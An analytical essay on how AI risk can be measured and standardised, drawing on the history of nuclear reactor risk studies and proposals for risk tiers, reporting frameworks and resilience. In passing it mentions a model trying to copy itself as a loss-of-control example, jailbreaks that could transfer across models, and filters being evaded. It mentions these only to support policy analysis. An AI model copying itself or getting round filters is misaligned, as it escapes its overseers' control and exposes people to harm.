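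Definitions also determine which harms officials can count as a reason to act. The year of ransomware attacks killed 20 people and did $800 million of damage. At $10 million per life, the total harm is $1 billion. A programme that cost hospitals and companies $100 million a year and halved the attacks would prevent $500 million of harm, five times its cost. But an agency that could count only catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it would have to count that benefit as zero, because no single attack was large enough. It would prefer a $100 million programme that lowered the yearly chance of a disaster killing 1,000 people by two percentage points, even though the expected benefit is only $200 million.

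The same agency would also leave out the $800 million in pay that people lost in the earlier example of the AI hiring program. Analysts doing a broader cost-benefit analysis would count the loss, but might treat part of it as a transfer if other applicants got the jobs. They would then have to decide separately how much weight to give unfairness, for which agencies have no equivalent of the value of a statistical life.

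## Should there be one common method, and must measurement come first?

If everyone assessed AI risk by the same method, regulators could compare the results and add them up. The nuclear industry has long experience of trying. Its first full risk estimate appeared in 1975, and the American regulator disowned the headline figure less than four years later but kept the method. (The worked examples in this section use invented figures.)

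### The reactor study

In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the Hanford weapons reactors, proposed breaking a reactor disaster into a chain of small failures and combining their probabilities. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that the company realised within eight months that it could not get realistic figures this way. Its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure, their failure data did not suit the calculation, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers understood both reactors and statistics.

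The US government tried again in 1972, using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 times, the fuel overheats this way once in 100,000 years.

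The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Sixty people worked on it over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They had to estimate the risk because no accident at an American commercial plant had released much radioactivity. Plants of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only melting rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year, so any lower figure had to come from the model.

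The study put a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident far lower, at 1 in 5 billion a year with 100 plants running, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 4,000 for road accidents. Its stated margin of error was a factor of five in either direction for the probabilities and a factor of four for the number of deaths. Its main comparison covered only deaths soon after an accident, not later cancers, which the study discussed separately.

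After a congressman expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that its margins of error were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

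They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the study's treatment of *common-cause failures*, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Suppose two pumps each fail one time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail one time in a million. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a fire, both fail about one time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

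Other errors made the risk look too high. For example, the study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had at the Browns Ferry plant. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* later concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

Lewis and colleagues also found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly. The executive summary, which most policymakers read instead of the full report, did not convey the full consequences of an accident or the uncertainty about its probability. The group still called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the operating record alone could prove.

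In January 1979 the NRC accepted the findings. Its chairman told Congress that the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC still allowed staff to use the study's estimates to compare designs, with due attention to the criticisms, but not as the main basis for a decision.

Comparisons between risks can be accurate even when the estimate of total risk is badly wrong. If a study puts one accident path at 1 in 10,000 a year and another at 1 in a million, and both figures are ten times too low, the first path is still 100 times as likely as the second. If only one of the figures is wrong, that ratio is wrong too.

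Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A fairly routine upset had led to a valve sticking open, which let coolant escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The 1975 study had identified such upsets, small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained only months before the accident that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this.

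According to the American Nuclear Society's history *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the study regained its credibility because it had identified key weaknesses behind the accident. The accident supported the study's list of dangers, but no single accident could confirm its figure of 1 in 5 billion. The NRC did not issue a general policy endorsing the method until 1995, 20 years after the study.

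### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers are in some ways closer to General Electric's position in 1953 than to the reactor team's in 1975. The reactor team could use failure records for pumps, valves and switches, although Lewis and colleagues often found these inadequate. An AI model has no such parts and changes much faster than a reactor. Unlike corrosion in a pipe, criminal misuse is also deliberately aimed at the weakest safeguard.

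Common-cause failures may be worse for AI too. If several companies train their models in similar ways, one jailbreak might work on all of them. An assessor who assumed that five companies' safeguards fail independently, and so multiplied their failure rates, would repeat the mistake about the pumps on a larger scale.

AI is easier to test than a nuclear reactor in one respect, because evaluators can run the same model a million times but engineers can't cause repeated meltdowns to measure how often they happen. Cyberattacks also leave a record. *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an Oxford University meeting of experts in 2025, predicts that AI will cause small cyber harms before large ones because it will exploit easy weaknesses first. Analysts could then correct their risk models before the worst attacks. They can't count on such early warnings for biological weapons or loss of control.

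Where data were insufficient, Lewis and colleagues advised analysts to map the possible accident sequences and state the limits of their knowledge. They said analysts should not be pressed for a number when they could at best set bounds on it. The study's most useful warning before Three Mile Island came from such a map. The same advice suits dangers such as loss of control, where developers can map the steps without knowing their probabilities.

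### Words, procedures, forms and numbers

A standard can make definitions, procedures, reporting forms or baselines uniform. Two companies might both define "severe" as at least 1,000 deaths, follow the same steps and fill in the same form. They could still report risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 for similar models if one estimated the risk its model adds to a world without AI and the other estimated the risk its model adds to a world that already has its competitors' models.

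Some projects standardise words. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* sorts more than 2,200 safeguards from 47 frameworks into shared categories, including by who should carry them out and which risks they address. This helps a regulator see whether two companies are describing the same kind of safeguard, but not how much either safeguard reduces the risk.

Formal standards mostly cover procedures. In 2023, ISO and IEC published guidance on AI risk management that adapts ISO 31000, and a separate standard for a company's AI management system. Auditors can certify that a company meets the management system standard, but the company still decides how much risk to accept, so two certified companies could accept very different levels of risk.

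The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write standards for the AI Act, including one on risk management. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. These standards matter more than ordinary guidance because a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. They also need to start from something other than an organisation's own objectives, which are the focus of ISO 31000.

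The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework standardises the form of companies' reports. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) describes it as a voluntary scheme that the OECD developed at the G7's request. It covers seven themes, such as identifying risks and managing incidents. The 2026 version combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they carry it out. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026. But if two companies both tick a box for testing dangerous capabilities, readers don't learn which company's model is more dangerous.

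The Oxford memo *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest towards common *numbers*. It proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Companies would classify a system before training, during training and after release, and reclassify it if the threat changed, for instance because someone found a new jailbreak.

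Caputo and colleagues accept that numbers will not work everywhere. Where the error bars are too large, they would define the tiers by scenarios, with the top tier for a scenario that fully comes true and lower tiers for partial versions. Where scenarios don't work either, they would use capabilities. This is sensible for managing each danger, but it limits comparison between them. If tier 3 meant an expected loss of $50 million a year for a cyber risk, but meant that a model had tried to copy itself for a loss-of-control risk, nobody could add the two or say which was worse.

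In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) says researchers should state which comparisons a score supports before they use it in a risk calculation. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Similarly, a model that solves 30 tasks is not necessarily twice as capable as one that solves 15.

Even a ranking may not exist. Suppose evaluators call one model more capable than another if it wins on at least two of three tests:

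| Test | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| Biology | Model B | Model C | Model A |
| Persuasion | Model C | Model A | Model B |

If model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, no single capability score can represent the results. Evaluators could still report the three tests separately, or decide how much each one matters. Perrier argues that showing where measurement is impossible would itself be useful. Perrier's paper only outlines a research programme, so regulators cannot yet adopt it as a method.

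| Proposal | What it would make uniform | What users could still do differently |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Categories of safeguards | Judge how well each safeguard works |
| ISO and IEC standards | Steps of risk management | Choose methods and acceptable risk |
| CEN and CENELEC standards | Steps that support compliance with the AI Act | Disagree about probabilities |
| Hiroshima framework | Topics and form of public reports | Choose what to measure |
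| Caputo and colleagues | Tiers, with numbers where possible | Estimate the same risk differently, until someone sets a method |
| Perrier | Rules for what a score can mean | Choose which qualities matter |

Nuclear power shows that a shared method does not guarantee comparable results. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plant owners to calculate accident probabilities but set no minimum standards for the calculations. If one owner leaves out fires and another includes them, their figures are not comparable, even if both use fault trees.

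### The case against an early standard

A standard can keep a poor measure in use. If regulators had written the hacking benchmark Cybench into a standard in 2025, that standard would already be useless for comparing the best models. If a regulator had adopted the reactor study's main comparison in 1975, it would have judged safety by early deaths alone. Changing a standard takes time, and companies that have built their procedures around the old version have a reason to resist.

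Companies could also game a common measure, as in the risk hacking described earlier. Caputo and colleagues propose a safety buffer, which would put borderline systems in the higher tier and would be larger where the measurement error is larger. Suppose the limit for a tier is a risk of 10 in 100,000 a year, and a company estimates its system's risk at 4. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the true risk could be as high as 8, and the system would stay in its tier. If it could be wrong by a factor of five, the true risk could be as high as 20, and the system would move up a tier.

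The company therefore gains by claiming that its estimate is precise. After a year of work by seven experts, Lewis and colleagues found overconfidence in the reactor study, even though its writers had no product to sell. A buffer would need either a margin of error set by independent reviewers or a fixed minimum that no company could reduce.

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski objects more broadly, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), that treating AI's harms as risks is itself a policy choice. She argues that risk regulation usually assumes people will adopt a technology and tries to fix its faults, though it might sometimes be better not to use the technology at all. Risk regulation also works best for harms that are easy to quantify, can make political decisions look technical, and typically does not compensate people who are harmed.

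Suppose a common method counts only deaths and financial losses, and a city considers software that predicts which families will neglect their children. Engineers might cut its error rate from 10% to 5% and report that the risk has halved. The method would not count a family's objection to being watched, or the view that the city should not use such software however accurate it is. Domino and Weedon (2026) similarly argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that presenting AI risk as a technical problem gives technical fixes priority over rights, accountability and remedies.

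Kaminski also distinguishes at least four models of risk regulation. One is the heavily quantitative model that American agencies developed from the 1960s to the 1980s. Another uses risk assessment for democratic oversight, as in the American law that requires federal agencies to publish the expected environmental effects of their projects. A single method for AI would probably favour one of these models, and the choice would affect who gets a say.

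### The total that nobody can add up

The main argument for a common method is that society bears the combined risk from all developers. Caputo and colleagues point out that companies' differing approaches make it hard to work out the total risk, how much each company contributes to it, and how systems might interact.

Suppose ten developers each assess the yearly risk that their models contribute to a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths. Six publish probabilities that add up to 0.3%. The other four call their risk "low". If "low" means 1 in 100,000, the total is still about 0.3%, but if it means 1 in 500, the total is about 1.1%. A government deciding how much to spend on preparation would face a nearly fourfold difference in the total, depending on what "low" means.

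Governments could standardise the question first and get much of the benefit of a common method without requiring one. Each developer would estimate the probability of the same event, over the same 12 months and against the same baselines, using any method it could defend. It would publish a range and enough of its working for outsiders to check. Regulators could then see where estimates conflict and, over time, which methods best predict smaller incidents.

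This would not satisfy Kaminski, because someone would still have to choose the events, and a list of disasters would leave out discrimination. Regulators could add questions about rights, which developers would answer in words, and invite affected people to comment. They could revise a list of questions more easily than a method built into every company's tools. The proposal would still produce some bad estimates, but it would expose disagreements that adopting a common method too early might hide.

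### Must measurement come first?

In nuclear power, safeguards came decades before a full risk estimate. Around 1950 an advisory committee under the physicist Edward Teller, unable to calculate the chance of an accident, proposed keeping people away from reactors:

Distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A reactor of 250,000 kilowatts would need an empty zone extending five miles. The committee said that its ignorance made such caution necessary. But the rule soon proved unworkable because the zones around some of Hanford's reactors extended beyond the edge of the huge site.

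Regulators then had designers list "credible" accidents, such as a major pipe rupture or the loss of outside power, and build a plant that could cope with each. They judged what was credible without calculating probabilities. Plants had emergency cooling and containment buildings long before 1975, and the containment at Three Mile Island kept in most of the radioactive material. So measurement did not have to come first. But the later estimate drew attention to small leaks and human error, which designers could miss if they focused on major ruptures.

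Governments face a similar choice about AI. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) describe it as a dilemma between acting on limited evidence and waiting for conclusive data that may arrive too late. Meanwhile, the share of firms in OECD countries that use AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

The article presents *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The guide recommends putting less weight on predicting probabilities and more on making society resilient. It has three aims, which one can apply to attacks on hospitals:

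- **Reduce vulnerability.** Hospitals fix known software flaws and keep backups offline.
- **Limit the spread of harm.** They separate their networks, so that an attack on one hospital doesn't shut down ten.
- **Preserve the ability to adapt.** They avoid depending on one AI supplier, and the government sets a date to review its rules.

None of these steps requires knowing the probability of an AI-assisted attack, and they also help against attackers who don't use AI. AEI's *Regulating artificial intelligence in a world of uncertainty* agrees with part of the diagnosis, arguing that risk management suits older, more predictable software but that generative AI needs a different framework because managing uncertainty differs from managing risk.

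Resilience can't undo every harm. Restoring a hospital's files from backups doesn't bring back patients who have died, and no society can recover from extinction. A government also can't strengthen every system at once, so it needs at least a rough idea of which are most exposed. The advice to stay adaptable doesn't always favour letting development continue, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

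### Which safeguards depend on the number?

Suppose a new model might enable an attack that would do $2 billion of damage, and experts' estimates of the yearly probability range from 0.1% to 10%. The expected harm is then between $2 million and $200 million a year. A government considers three measures, each on its own. One of them, backups, would also prevent $15 million a year in losses from ordinary crime and faults.

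| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of the AI harm it prevents | Net benefit at 0.1% | Net benefit at 1% | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups | $10 million | 30% | $5.6 million | $11 million | $65 million |
| More safety tests | $1 million | 10% | −$0.8 million | $1 million | $19 million |
| Withholding the model | $100 million in lost benefits | 90% | −$98 million | −$82 million | $80 million |

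Backups are worth buying at every estimate, because the ordinary losses they prevent cover their cost. More tests could waste $0.8 million a year but could save $19 million, so most governments would probably pay for them without a better estimate. But withholding the model makes sense only if the probability is above about 5.6%, and a mistake in either direction would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

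Measurement is therefore most valuable for the third decision. Suppose the three probabilities are equally likely. Withholding the model would lose about $33 million a year on average, so the government would release it. If research could reveal the true probability first, the government would withhold the model only if the probability was 10%, and would gain $80 million a year by doing so. That case has a one-in-three chance, so the research would be worth up to about $27 million a year. It would only need to show whether the probability was above or below 5.6%.

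Screening orders for synthetic DNA also guards against attackers who don't use AI, so the case for it depends less on estimates of AI risk. The case for a long pause in AI development, or a ban on whole kinds of model, depends on those estimates much more, because these measures would sacrifice large benefits if the danger turned out to be small. People who fear an irreversible catastrophe may still support a pause even if the catastrophe is unlikely, but they should say roughly what probability would justify one.

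Caputo and colleagues suggest that some safeguards might be worth requiring regardless of cost, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. The case for this is strong because theft would undo several other safeguards at once. A thief can remove the filters from a stolen model, and nobody can get every copy back. But cost should still matter beyond basic precautions, which a developer should take at almost any risk estimate. Whether to spend another $1 billion a year on security depends on how much harm the model could do.

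They compare such requirements with a *risk budget*, under which a company may choose any safeguards that bring its risk down to an acceptable level. A risk budget lets companies look for the cheapest safeguards, but it works only if someone can measure how much each one reduces risk. Requirements are cruder but may be better while the science of measuring this is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. A regulator could start with requirements and allow more choice as the measurements improve.

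Safeguards can also supply the missing measurements. Suppose analysts assume that two people a year seriously try to use a model to build a weapon. The developer then installs a filter, and reviewers of the blocked requests find 20 people who appear to be making serious attempts. The analysts should raise their estimate at least tenfold, since this count leaves out anyone who got past the filter. If the developer had waited for a reliable estimate before installing the filter, it would have lacked one of the best sources of data for that estimate.
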